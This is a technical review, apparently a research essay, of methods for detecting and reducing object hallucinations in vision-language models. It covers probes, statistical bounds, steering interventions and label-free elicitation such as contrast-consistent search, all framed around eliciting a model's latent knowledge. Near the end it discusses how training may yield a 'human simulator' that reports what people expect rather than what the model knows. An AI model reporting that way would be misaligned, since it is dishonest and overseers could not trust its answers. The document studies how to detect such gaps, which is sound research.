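This may explain an apparent conflict in the evidence on attention. Wang and colleagues found that in the later layers, models attend to the image about equally strongly for real and hallucinated objects, and the supplement reports the same for four models. Yet SVAR detects hallucinations fairly well. Both results could be right, because SVAR is normally computed from earlier layers of LLaVA. But if its score mostly tracks position, there is less of a conflict to explain.

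The percentages show how far the scores move, but not how much of each detector's accuracy comes from position. A detector's scores could rise along the caption and still separate real from hallucinated words at any given point. Chen and colleagues checked this by combining detectors and measuring the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Random scores would give an AUPRC equal to the share of hallucinated objects, here 0.23. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, position alone reached 0.51, and adding SVAR and PAS raised this only to 0.53. Adding the two similarity detectors gave 0.61, adding internal confidence gave 0.66, and adding the output scores gave 0.71.

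In some newer models, the attention scores carry information beyond position. They detected hallucinated words substantially better than position did in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma-4, and the editing test also changed them less in these models. On a second photograph collection, Objects365, SVAR scored 0.72 for Qwen3-VL and position only 0.57. But in Qwen3.5-9B, the best detector, GLSim, scored only 0.797 on COCO, compared with 0.783 for position.

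*HaloProbe* (2026) deals with this by separating a word's position and repetitions from the internal signals, and estimating the probability that the word is correct given both. By Bayes' rule,

odds of a false word = odds given position alone × P(signals | false, position) / P(signals | real, position)

The last ratio is what the internal signals add. If they only measure position, it is always 1.

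### Grey pictures and small objects

Chen and colleagues also replaced each photograph with a plain grey image, kept the caption and its labels, and computed the detectors' scores again. A detector that relies on the picture should fail this test. Internal confidence and the two output scores fell to about chance or below, and the similarity detectors ended slightly above chance. SVAR and PAS kept most of their performance in both LLaVA models and InstructBLIP, so they could still pick out false words when the model had no photograph to look at.

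So a detector can predict that a word is false from a cue such as its position in the caption, without using anything the model represents about the image. Its predictions may be useful for flagging doubtful words, but they are no evidence that the model represents an object's absence.

Such a detector fails when the errors move to a different part of the caption. Chen and colleagues asked the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things first, a natural request for a blind user who can already guess the main contents of a room. This brought many hallucinations to the start of the caption. To keep the comparison fair, they scored only objects that appeared in both the new caption and the ordinary one. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR and PAS fell to near chance and did worse than internal confidence and the similarity detectors. Their performance dropped less in the three newer models.

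The grey image was also used to sort hallucinations by their likely source. If the model would still choose the same false word after the same caption text when given the grey image, the error probably comes from language. On these errors, every internal detector beat both output scores for LLaVA-1.5-13B, by 0.12 to 0.24 in AUPRC. On the remaining hallucinations, the internal detectors had no consistent advantage, and in Qwen3-VL and InternVL2 the output scores beat all of them.

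This is roughly what we would expect if many of the remaining errors start in the visual processing. If the visual tokens already represent a blurry patch as a cell phone, a detector that reads those tokens will repeat the mistake. Errors that come from language are better candidates for a perception–report gap, because the visual tokens may be right while the caption is wrong. But a detector's success on these errors is evidence of such a gap only if the detector depends on the picture.

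### What internal confidence leaves open

The objection about position does not apply to internal confidence, because the visual tokens come before the caption and nothing in the caption can change their hidden states. "Bench" gets the same confidence whether it is the fifth word or the ninetieth. The score may still correlate weakly with position, since small objects tend to be mentioned later and to produce a weaker signal in the hidden states, but that correlation would come from the image.

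In the grey-image test, every caption was paired with the same grey picture, so internal confidence varied only with the word. It then detected hallucinations no better than chance. Its usual success therefore doesn't come from some words, such as "person", scoring low in every photograph.

Internal confidence has a lower average AUROC (0.762) than position, but position predicts where models make errors, whereas internal confidence measures how much information about an object one lens can recover from the image's hidden states. The 0.762 is best read as a lower limit on that information. Some of the shortfall may come from the lens, which misses a person it decodes as a skier, some from CHAIR's labels, and some from objects the model misperceived. Only misperception would mean that the information was absent. The difference between InstructBLIP's 0.88 and InternVL3.5-8B's 0.63 may therefore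 be due to how well the lens suits each model, not how accurately each model perceives images.

Testing for a perception–report gap requires comparing internal confidence with the model's output, and here the advantage of internal confidence is small. It beat entropy by 0.04 on average across the six models. The advantage was 0.11 for InternVL2 and 0.01 for Qwen3-VL, while entropy was ahead by 0.06 for InternVL3.5-8B. Jiang and colleagues had found much larger advantages of 0.21 for LLaVA and 0.28 for InstructBLIP. Part of the difference probably comes from their output baseline, which was the highest probability among a word's tokens, while Chen and colleagues used the first token. Once a model has written "surf", the rest of "surfboard" is nearly certain, so the highest probability can hide doubt about the object.

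Even the better output scores are imperfect measures of what a model would report. A low probability for "bench" may reflect doubt that there is a bench, or only that the model could equally well have mentioned a tree. Self-asking avoids this ambiguity because a model asked "Is there a bench?" divides its probability between "yes" and "no", not among all the objects it could mention.

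## Estimates of how often encoded evidence goes unused

AUROC measures how well a signal ranks pictures overall, so a probe could have a high AUROC and still fail on the pictures the model gets wrong. Estimating how often a model fails to use evidence it has encoded therefore requires looking only at its errors. Veikherman and colleagues did this for questions about the colour, material and shape of objects. They estimate that the hidden states contained the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

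The quantity they are after is

μ = P(the model encoded the needed visual evidence | its answer is wrong)

If a model calls a red traffic light green, it may never have encoded the red, or it may have encoded it and answered "green" anyway. μ is the share of errors in which the model encoded evidence for the correct answer. Nobody can observe this directly, so μ is estimated as the share of errors in which a probe finds such evidence.

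### A probe built on rankings

The test used 6,074 photographs from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a collection in which annotators marked objects and recorded their attributes. The models had to choose from a list of 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes.

For a question about a yellow car, the probe applies the logit lens to the visual tokens that cover the car and checks how "yellow" ranks against the other colours:

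score(visual token, layer) = share of rival colour words that rank below "yellow"

If "yellow" ranks above eight of the ten other colours at some patch, the score there is 0.8. Averaging over the car's patches gives one number per layer, and a logistic regression uses these numbers to decide whether there is evidence for yellow. Using ranks seems to help a lot. A patch on a car may give most of its probability to "car" and little to any colour, but "yellow" can still rank above "blue". On LLaVA's colour questions, the ranking probe had an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.79 for a version of Jiang and colleagues' internal confidence.

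The model also has to find the car. The most accurate check for this compares the attention from the word "car" in the question to patches inside the car's outline with its attention to patches outside it. The evidence counts as encoded only if both this check and the colour probe are positive. Together they reached an AUROC of 0.95 on LLaVA.

### Bounds for an imperfect probe

The probe can miss evidence that is there or detect evidence that isn't, for instance by guessing that a fire hydrant is red. Veikherman and colleagues therefore derive bounds on μ that allow for both errors.

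Let n be the share of errors in which the probe finds no evidence. In some of these the probe missed evidence that was there, and in the rest there was none to find:

n = m · μ + c · (1 − μ)

Here m is how often the probe finds nothing when the model encoded the evidence, and c is how often it finds nothing when the evidence is missing. The term m · μ can't be negative, so leaving it out gives

n ≥ c · (1 − μ), and therefore μ ≥ 1 − n/c

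The trouble is that nobody knows which errors lack the evidence, so nobody can measure c. The researchers replace it with something they can measure. They add noise to the object in each picture that the model got wrong, run the probe again, and take the share with no detected evidence, n₋. Then they assume that

c ≥ n₋

In words, the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is really missing as it does on the noisy pictures. The reasoning is that noise only weakens the evidence, so some noisy pictures should still contain enough for the probe to find. Under this assumption,

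μ ≥ 1 − n/n₋

As a made-up example, suppose the probe finds no evidence in 16% of errors, and in 70% of the same errors once the object is made noisy. Then the model had encoded the evidence in at least 1 − 0.16/0.70, or about 77%, of its errors.

The upper bound works the same way. Let d be the share of errors in which the probe does find evidence, s the rate at which it finds evidence that is there, and f the rate at which it reports evidence that is missing:

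d = s · μ + f · (1 − μ) ≥ s · μ, and therefore μ ≤ d/s

This time the researchers blur everything except the object, which should make the evidence clearer, and measure the detection rate d₊. If s ≥ d₊, then μ ≤ d/d₊.

On the real data, the lower bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The upper bound provides very little information. Blurring the surroundings raised detection on LLaVA's errors only from 86.5% to 88.8%, which puts the bound at about 97%.

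### How firm the estimates are

The lower bounds depend on the assumption about c. The published figures imply that, after the noise, the probe found no evidence in about 69% of LLaVA's errors and 77% of Qwen's. If c is lower than that, the bounds may be too high. But the claim that most errors involve encoded evidence requires a much weaker assumption. It holds for LLaVA as long as c is above about 31%, since 1 − 0.156/0.31 is roughly a half. For Qwen, c would have to be above 60%, which leaves a smaller margin below the 77% figure.

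The true value of c might be lower than the noise test suggests, because noise wipes out misleading cues along with real evidence, whereas a naturally difficult picture may keep the misleading cues. If a hydrant is too dimly lit for its colour to be visible, the model may answer "black" while the lens still ranks "red" highly, because hydrants are usually red. The probe would then wrongly indicate that the picture contained evidence of the colour. In another respect, the researchers were cautious, using a noise level of 30%, at which people can still recognise the object. At 90%, the probe found evidence in only 10.4% of LLaVA's errors, and the same formula would have given a bound of about 85%.

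The labels are a bigger worry. To shorten the lists of options, the researchers merged the annotators' descriptions, so that cream and beige count as white, off-white counts as gray, and octagonal counts as triangular. A model that calls a cream wall yellow is therefore marked wrong. Its hidden states may well support both "white" and "yellow". If so, the probe finds evidence for "white", and the answer is counted as a failure to use that evidence. The test also doesn't check whether the hidden states support the right answer more strongly than the model's own. Running the probe on the wrong answers too would show how often they do.

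The probe also has the advantage of being given the object's location, which comes from the annotators' outline. The model must also find the right object, in photographs that contain more than 17 objects on average.

Boosting the model's attention to the object corrected errors about twice as often when the probe had detected evidence as when it hadn't, so the probe seems to pick up something the model can use. But the probe learns from correct answers that people recorded, so its success shows that the information is in the network without establishing that the model knows it. Both models are also small and no longer new.

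### Adapting the bounds to absent objects

Veikherman and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to questions like "Is there a bicycle in the image?" The probe would search the whole image for the word "bicycle", and it would be trained on labels recording which images contain a bicycle. This is straightforward when the image contains one. When a model hallucinates a lamp, the right answer is "no", and the obvious adaptation is to count the evidence as encoded whenever the probe finds no lamp.

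This counts the probe's failure to detect a lamp as evidence that the model encoded the lamp's absence. A broken probe that never detects anything would therefore appear to show that the model encoded the absence in 100% of its hallucinations.

The bounds are meant to guard against bad probes, but the lower bound is useful only if noise makes the probe err more often, and here it does the opposite. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the probe wrongly finds a lamp in 10% of hallucinations, but in only 4% once the picture is noisy, because noise makes everything harder to find. The lower bound is then 1 − 0.10/0.04, or −150%, which is uninformative. A useful transformation would have to make the lamp's absence less evident while keeping "no" as the right answer. Covering the corner where a lamp might stand could do this, but a probe that detects only lamps would still find none, because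 it doesn't register whether a lamp would have been visible.

Missing parts look more promising because they have a location. A researcher could add noise where a missing handlebar should be, or blur everything else. But the probe would have to recognise that the part is missing, and searching for the part may not be enough. In *MissingBench-Verified*, the object detector Grounding DINO reported the part in 89.2% of the pictures edited to remove it and 90.0% of the originals. A probe trained on edited pictures might instead respond to traces of the editing. Adding noise to the same spot would destroy those traces and stop the probe from responding, so the lower bound would be high even if the probe had never recognised that the part was missing.

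### Errors about presence

Other studies have sorted errors about whether an object is present, without such bounds, and their results are much less favourable to the idea of unused evidence. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, applied the logit lens to 200 errors per model on POPE's hardest questions, at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms. The right answer was the top word in at least one middle layer in 74.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors, 91.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's and 68.5% of InternVL3-8B's.

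These figures look similar to Veikherman and colleagues' estimates, but they come almost entirely from objects that the models missed. When LLaVA wrongly answered "no", a middle layer ranked "yes" first in all 148 cases. When it wrongly answered "yes", which is the actual hallucination, a middle layer ranked "no" first in only about 1 of 52 cases. The simplest explanation is that LLaVA's middle layers favour "yes" whatever the picture shows, which is correct whenever the final answer is a wrong "no". Zhang reports the same split for the other models, with less than 5% for wrong "yes" answers, although the study's own counts imply 18 out of 42 for Qwen. The test also counts only the top word, so a middle layer could give "no" a higher score on pictures without a lamp than on others and still fail the test.

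Ding, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *See, Think, Use*, used only model outputs to estimate how often evidence goes unused. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B whether objects were present in photographs and in copies with one object edited out, and separately asked the models to draw a box around each object they had asked about. When the boxes were right but the answer was wrong, they counted the evidence as seen but unused. By this standard, only about 15% of Qwen's wrong answers and 27% of InternVL's involved unused evidence.

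The 15% estimate differs from the 70% and 84% estimates partly because they count different things as evidence. Drawing a box is another kind of report, and whatever makes a model say "yes" may also make it draw a box where there is nothing. The boxes also miss some of the information the models have. When Qwen drew a box for an object that was no longer there, it still correctly answered "no" 46.7% of the time at high resolution. So 15% is probably too low, but nobody has shown that the true figure for hallucinated objects is close to 70%.

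Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Priors*, go further and trace many of these errors to faulty visual features. Noise, lower resolution or a weaker vision encoder reduced average accuracy on POPE from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%, while a stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%. The features therefore matter, but it's unclear how many of the original errors came from missing evidence, because the stronger encoder produced a net reduction in errors of only about 14%, and clearer features might also help a model use evidence it already had.

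### Looking, recognising and knowing

*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured where models direct their attention in pictures where people had marked the region containing the answer. In the deeper layers, the models attended to that region more than to the rest of the picture, even when they answered wrongly.

This agrees with Veikherman and colleagues that many errors happen after the model has found the right place. But a model that misreads a 3 as an 8 is also attending to the right place, so its attention can't show that it encoded the right answer. If the question is about an absent lamp, there is no region to attend to. The averages also don't show what share of the errors fit the pattern. *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem with averages by checking each question separately. It counts the cases in which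 a model extracts the relevant information and solves the problem in separate calls, yet fails when asked directly.

Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted errors on questions that need outside knowledge, such as where an insect in a photograph is native to. They gave four models a series of tests:

1. Does the model recognise the insect? It has to say "yes" to the right name and "no" to three wrong ones.
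2. If so, does it answer the original question correctly?
3. If not, does it succeed when the question names the insect?

For every model and on both collections of questions, at least 69% of the failures came after recognition. That is close to Veikherman and colleagues' estimates, but the explanation is mostly different. The largest group was usually questions that the model still got wrong after it was given the subject's name, which suggests that it lacked the fact. Naming the subject fixed the answer for only 13% to 21% of all questions, which are the nearest equivalent to unused evidence. Veikherman and colleagues point out that their method would be harder to apply to questions like these, because a wrong answer may reflect missing knowledge as well as missing or unused visual evidence.

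The two divisions can classify errors caused by yes-bias differently. A model that says "yes" to every name fails the recognition test, so Vo and colleagues would class the insect as unknown to it, even if its hidden states distinguished the right name perfectly. With a probe, the same error might count as unused evidence. The frequency of their fifth outcome, failure because of a poor picture, doesn't show how common such failures are, because Vo and colleagues created those cases by degrading pictures until recognition failed and then chose how many to keep.

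They also trained probes to predict the outcomes before the model answered. The probes easily distinguished degraded pictures from unfamiliar subjects, with an AUPRC of 0.97 against 0.31 for random scores. But they were barely better than random scores, at 0.54 against 0.50, at distinguishing facts that the model lacked from facts that it could recall when given the name. This second distinction matters more for eliciting latent knowledge, because no method can elicit a fact that the model doesn't have.

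## Interventions on the internal signal

A probe can detect from a model's internal signals that a photograph contains no lamp, even if the model never uses that information. To test whether the model uses a signal, researchers can change it and see whether the model's description of the photograph changes too. If removing the lamp signal changes what the model says about lamps and little else, the model was using that signal.

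A researcher can get a weaker result by training a probe and raising the model's score for "no" whenever the probe finds no lamp. The answers will improve if the probe is accurate, but this only shows that someone outside the model can use the signal to correct its output. It does not establish that the model had latent knowledge of the lamp's absence.

Many interventions also make a model say "no" more often whatever the picture shows. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on images with the object and on images without it, gives some protection against this, because a model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. But a model with a strong yes-bias can raise its balanced accuracy just by moving its cut-off, which leaves the AUROC and d′ unchanged. If the bell curves for images with and without the object are equally wide, the most it can reach this way is Φ(d′/2). A gain in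 balanced accuracy is clear evidence of better discrimination only if it takes the model above this limit.

### Erasing and swapping objects

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues removed objects from captions by editing the visual tokens of LLaVA and InstructBLIP. Their method, ProjectAway, runs the object's name through the language model and takes the hidden state t at the name's last token. It then changes the hidden state k of every visual token that overlaps with t (k · t > 0):

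new k = k − α · (k · t / ‖t‖²) · t

With α = 1, the edit removes exactly the component of k along t. With α = 3.5, the value used for LLaVA, it reverses that component, so 1 unit along t becomes −2.5 units.

Jiang and colleagues applied the edit to one object at a time across 5,000 photographs and had the models write new captions. The edit removed 86.0% of the hallucinated objects from LLaVA's captions but only 6.9% of the real ones. The figures for InstructBLIP were 83.3% and 16.2%. They suggest that hallucinated objects are easier to remove because they are more weakly represented in the visual tokens.

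If an object were classed as hallucinated whenever the edit removed its word, the balanced accuracy for LLaVA would be about 90%. Part of that accuracy may have nothing to do with the picture, because hallucinated objects tend to come late in a caption, and the end of a rewritten caption probably changes more easily than the beginning, whatever the edit. Erasing an unrelated word such as "giraffe" would show how many hallucinated objects disappear anyway. In the closest test to this control, all the real objects were erased at once. The share of LLaVA's captions with a hallucinated object then rose slightly, from 51.1% to 52.4%, so edits of this kind don't reduce hallucination in general.

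Using ProjectAway to erase all the hallucinated objects at once removed 72.8% of them from LLaVA's captions. But the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell only from 14.6% to 11.2%, so LLaVA must have hallucinated other objects in their place. ProjectAway seems to suppress particular words more than it makes the model describe the image accurately.

In these experiments, human annotations determined which objects to erase. Jiang and colleagues then used the model's internal confidence to choose them instead, and the number of hallucinated objects in 500 LLaVA captions fell from 583 to 444. This method is closer to what ELK requires, although they had used labelled photographs to choose α and the layers to edit.

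The visual tokens may contain weak support for a hallucinated object, since the edit would have changed nothing if they had no overlap with the object's name. In that case, the visual tokens would be partly wrong too, not just the caption. However, two hidden states can also overlap for reasons unrelated to the object.

Swapping two objects gives better evidence that LLaVA uses such information. The author of the lamp test took directions for "dog" and "cat" from the Jacobian lens and exchanged the amounts of each at the positions that hold the picture and the prompt. If a hidden state contains d units of dog and c units of cat, the edit in effect produces

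new dog = d + α(c − d)

new cat = c + α(d − c)

so α = 1 is an exact exchange. LLaVA had described a Dalmatian standing on a grassy field. After the swap it described a cat with black and white spots standing on grass. When a cup stood next to the dog, swapping the dog left the cup unchanged. Swapping two words unrelated to the picture, at the same strength, had no effect either, which rules out the possibility that any disturbance of this size would change the description.

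At α = 1, LLaVA only became undecided between the dog and the cat, and it switched fully at an α of about 1.25 to 1.5. It therefore probably has evidence of the dog outside this direction. The swap also replaces one visible thing with another, so we can learn little from it about how LLaVA handles absent objects. A more relevant experiment would raise and lower the "lamp" signal in photographs without a lamp and record the yes/no answer. LLaVA said "yes" both when the signal was naturally high and when it was naturally low, so its answer may hardly depend on the signal.

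### Adding the same vector to every picture

*MissingBench-Verified* tests an intervention that directly targets reports of absence. The researchers averaged Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states separately over photographs with a part removed and over the originals, then took the difference between the two averages. They added this vector at layer 27 while the model reasoned about 179 other pairs. The table gives the size of the added vector as a multiple of that difference, with d′ and the cut-off c calculated from the published rates. The last row shows results for the careful-inspector prompt, which they tested on all 452 pairs without adding the vector.

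| Push | Edits correct | Originals correct | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 97.2% | 62.6% | 1.33 | −1.25 |
| 2 | 36.9% | 94.4% | 65.6% | 1.25 | −0.96 |
| 4 | 45.8% | 92.2% | 69.0% | 1.31 | −0.76 |
| 8 | 65.2% | 78.2% | 71.7% | 1.17 | −0.19 |
| None, careful-inspector prompt | 45.6% | 92.5% | 69.0% | 1.33 | −0.78 |

The strongest push raised correct "not visible" answers from 27.9% to 65.2%, but it also raised false ones on the originals from 2.8% to 21.8%. Balanced accuracy rose by 9 points to 71.7%, but d′ did not rise. With a d′ of 1.33, moving the cut-off alone could have brought balanced accuracy higher, to about 75%. The push of strength 4 had almost the same effect as asking the model to be careful.

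This is what one would expect from adding the same vector to every picture. If v is the vector and the model's score for "not visible" is a weighted sum w · h of the hidden state, then

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

The push raises every picture's score by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The later layers are not linear and could have changed the ranking, but the AUROC for answers given without reasoning barely moved. It was 0.828 before a push at layer 18 in the direction the probe had learned, and 0.825 after. The same push raised correct "not visible" answers from 37.4% to 54.7%, false ones from 5.6% to 13.4%, and balanced accuracy from 65.9% to 70.7%.

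The steering shows that later layers respond to the vector. What they are responding to is much less clear, because the average difference between activations on edited and original photographs includes any traces of editing. Adding the vector also does not show that the model normally relies on it. A test could remove this direction from the model's activations on edited photographs it gets right, and check whether it starts to call the missing parts visible.

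Pushing along the probe's direction at layer 27 hardly changed the answers the model gave after reasoning, even though that direction separated the 179 pairs with an AUROC of 0.90. A direction that is good for reading a signal may therefore not be one that the model uses. However, the comparison with the line joining the two averages isn't quite fair, because the same number means a smaller push along the probe's direction. The researchers measured each push in units of the gap between the averages along the direction in question, and that gap is largest along the line joining them.

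A push that depends on the picture would have a better chance of improving discrimination. One could amplify whatever signal each picture already produces:

new h = h + b · (u · (h − m)) · u

Here u is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the signal, m is the average hidden state, and b is the strength. This moves edited photographs further towards "not visible" and originals further towards "visible". If the AUROC of the model's answers then rose towards the probe's, it would suggest the model had the signal but gave it too little weight. Crossed pictures and questions, as in the bicycle example, would still be needed to rule out editing traces.

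### Feeding a probe's output back

Nguyen and colleagues made a correction that does depend on the input. A small neural network, trained on 500 of their labelled questions about film clips, read the model's hidden state and estimated the probability P that a question contained a false detail. They then raised the scores of both rejection options, one for a false visual detail and one for a false audio detail:

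new score = old score + σ(γ(Pᵖ − a)) · (s · Δ + δ)

Δ is how far the better rejection option trails the best ordinary answer, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. They tuned the other constants (γ, p, a, s and δ) separately for each model and added a correction for any preference between the two rejection options. They call the method probe-guided logit adjustment.

Averaged over the eight models, correct rejections of false details rose from about 11% to 54%, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell from about 65% to 52%. Balanced accuracy rose by 15 points, from 38% to 53%.

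That gain is less impressive than it sounds because it starts from only 38%. A system could reach a balanced accuracy of 50% by ignoring the films and rejecting every question, choosing the visual option for questions about sight and the audio option for questions about sound. It would get every ordinary question wrong and every misleading one right. So 12 of the 15 points require no information about whether a detail is true.

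The adjustment still does better than random rejection. If the original models rejected a random fifth of all questions, their accuracy on ordinary questions would also fall to about 52%, but they would reject only about 29% of the false details instead of 54%. Nguyen and colleagues also report that when ordinary accuracy may fall by at most 3 points, the adjustment raises balanced accuracy by 9.9 points, whereas random rejection with the same loss would raise it by less than one. The gains reported with a limit may be slightly too high. With a limit of 10 points, the reported gain is 15.9 points, which is more than the gain with no limit, so the two calculations probably differ in some way.

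The researchers say that for seven of the eight models the adjustment moves the decision boundary towards rejection and doesn't improve perception. It seems to reject the right questions more often than chance, but that ability comes from a trained network outside the model. Even when this network classifies a question as ordinary with full confidence, the formula still applies 12% to 46% of the boost, depending on the constants, which helps explain the lost accuracy.

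The gains may also come from the wording of the questions rather than the films, since the wording gives away some of the false details. Running the same adjustment with a classifier given only the words would show how much of the improvement depends on the films' images and sound. Another useful baseline would raise the rejection scores by the same amount on every question, so that only the model's own scores determined which questions it rejected.

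### Retraining the output layer

Li and colleagues changed the model itself, but only its output layer, which contains about 2% of its weights. Their method, Obliviate, has the model caption photographs from its training data and compares the objects it mentions with those in the original captions. It then cuts out the phrases that contain hallucinated objects. Training minimises

loss = −log P(correct text) + α · log P(hallucinated phrases)

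so correct text becomes more likely and the hallucinated phrases less likely. For LLaVA-1.5-7B they used 12,000 captions with hallucinations and 36,000 other examples.

On POPEv2, LLaVA's balanced accuracy rose from 72.2% to about 83%, but moving the cut-off alone could have brought it to about 80%. So perhaps 3 points of the 11-point gain required better discrimination.

The same calculation gives mixed results for the other models. Across the seven retrained models, d′ rose by 0.13 on average. Qwen2-VL-72B's d′ rose the most, from 1.97 to 2.34, while LLaVA-NeXT-13B's fell slightly. Some of these changes could be due to chance or to the two bell curves having different widths.

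Even a small improvement from retraining the output layer would be informative. When a model answers "yes" or "no" with its first word, retraining this layer does not change the hidden state used to predict that word. Any improvement in discrimination must therefore come from information that had already reached that position but that the old layer did not extract. Probes that averaged over many positions could not show this. But the retrained layer learned from labelled captions, so it is closer to a new reporter attached to the model than to a way of finding out what the old one was about to output. The modest rise in d′ also suggests that the old layer was not missing much.

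### Directing attention to the picture

Veikherman and colleagues increased the attention from the question's words to the visual tokens inside the object's outline, in every layer, without giving the model a new verdict or direction. They added α to the raw attention scores, which multiplies those weights by e^α before the model rescales all the weights to sum to 1. They chose α = 2, a factor of about 7.4.

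The intervention corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found evidence for the right answer, compared with 12% of other errors. It also made 4.74% of the correct answers wrong. LLaVA got about 39% of the questions wrong, so at these rates the intervention would correct roughly nine answers per hundred questions and make three wrong.

A greater tendency to say "no" can't explain this result, because the questions asked for a colour, a material or a shape. But most of the errors with detected evidence remained, and the intervention needs an annotator's outline of the object, which gives the model the object's location.

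For captions, nobody has to supply an outline if the intervention directs attention to the whole picture. Jana, Mittal and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering*, show that doing this all the time can backfire. PAI, an earlier method that boosts attention to the picture at every word, made LLaVA add a giraffe statue and a boat to a scene of people flying kites. Their own method, BRACS, acts only when attention to the picture is low. If h is the average raw attention score that the current word gives to the visual tokens, τ is the minimum they want, and g is the direction in which h rises fastest, BRACS adds

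(τ − h) / ‖g‖² · g

to the hidden state whenever h is below τ. This is the smallest change that brings h back up to τ.

Shorter captions also lower the hallucination score, so one has to check recall, the share of the objects in the picture that the caption mentions. When LLaVA always chose the most likely next word, PAI lowered the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 47.8% to 44.3% but reduced recall by almost 4 points, while BRACS lowered the share to 40.0% and reduced recall by 1.6 points. When LLaVA chose its words with some randomness, BRACS lowered the share from 56.6% to 47.2% and raised recall from 73.1% to 74.9%. This last result is better evidence of improved discrimination than any of the steering results on missing parts.

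Directing LLaVA's attention to the picture may bring in visual information that had not yet affected the word being written, or it may weaken the influence of the caption so far. The effect of this intervention therefore isn't evidence that LLaVA had already registered the false objects as absent.

A researcher cannot boost a model's attention to an absent lamp, because no part of the picture corresponds to it. But a missing handlebar has an expected location, so they could boost attention there in both the edited photograph and the original, and compare the model's AUROC before and after. If the AUROC rose, the model would have had usable evidence of the missing handlebar but not used it.

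## Elicitation methods that use no labels

Almost every method so far depends on labels at some point. People can label dogs and film clips, but the owners of the vault can't label a theft they don't understand. ELK therefore needs methods that work without labels for such cases.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state this problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Its developers can check its answers about temperature but not about sunshine, which nobody measured. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The obstacle is again that a direct translator and a human simulator can behave identically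 in training. The theorem doesn't establish how often training goes wrong, and it doesn't cover methods that use the network's internals.

A probe trained on labelled absences uses the network's internal activations, but its labels record what a person sees in the photograph, so it may have learned to predict that person's judgement. Using it where nobody can check the answer also means relying on it to generalise from lamps to something quite different, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation. This may sometimes work, but high accuracy on more photographs of lamps is not evidence that it does.

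### Contrast-consistent search

A method without labels has to exploit some property that true answers have and most other things lack. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), was designed for text models, but one could apply it to photographs as follows.

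1. Give the model a photograph and the question "Is there a lamp in this image?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the hidden state at the last token each time. The two states differ because one input ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and also because one answer is true and the other false.
3. Reduce the first difference by subtracting the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state.
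4. Train a linear probe that turns each state into a probability that the answer is true. Call this p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".

Training minimises the average over all photographs of

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 achieves that without distinguishing anything, so the second term, for confidence, penalises a probe that gives neither answer a low probability. For a single photograph, the loss works out like this:

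| Probe's verdict | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lamp | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Lamp | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both answers false | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Both answers true | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

After training, the probe's estimate that there is a lamp is ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻), which is 0.1 in the first row.

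Reversing all of a probe's answers leaves the CCS loss unchanged, so CCS sorts the photographs into two groups without indicating which group has the lamps. Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate, which requires labels, but they also describe a way to identify the groups without labels, using conjunctions. Suppose the probe puts "there is a lamp" in one group and "there is a dog" in the other. One of the statements must be false, so "there is a lamp and a dog" is false too, and whichever group it falls into is the group of false statements.

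Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six text models and ten collections of questions. Without one model that had trained on most of those collections, the models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, compared with 71.2% for CCS and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Moving the models' cut-off so that they gave each answer equally often raised their accuracy to 67.2%, which accounts for about half of CCS's advantage over the models' own answers.

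The result for UnifiedQA, one of the six models, was more encouraging. When Burns and colleagues tried to mislead it by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one, its own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The errors caused by the misleading text are somewhat like hallucinations that come from language. However, most of the other models resisted this text, so the evidence comes mainly from one model.

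### Features that could win in photographs

The proof by Farquhar and colleagues that any yes/no feature can satisfy the CCS loss is very short. Let h be 1 for photographs taken indoors and 0 for the rest, and take a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its loss is

[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

because h is always 0 or 1. The probe has the lowest possible loss, but it detects rooms instead of lamps. The proof doesn't show that training would find this probe, or that a linear probe could compute h.

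Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, then tried to find out whether each review was positive using CCS and two simpler label-free methods. All three methods did no better than guessing. The simpler ones had sorted the reviews by the added word, and so had many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. When the text instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods detected her opinion and not the reviewer's.

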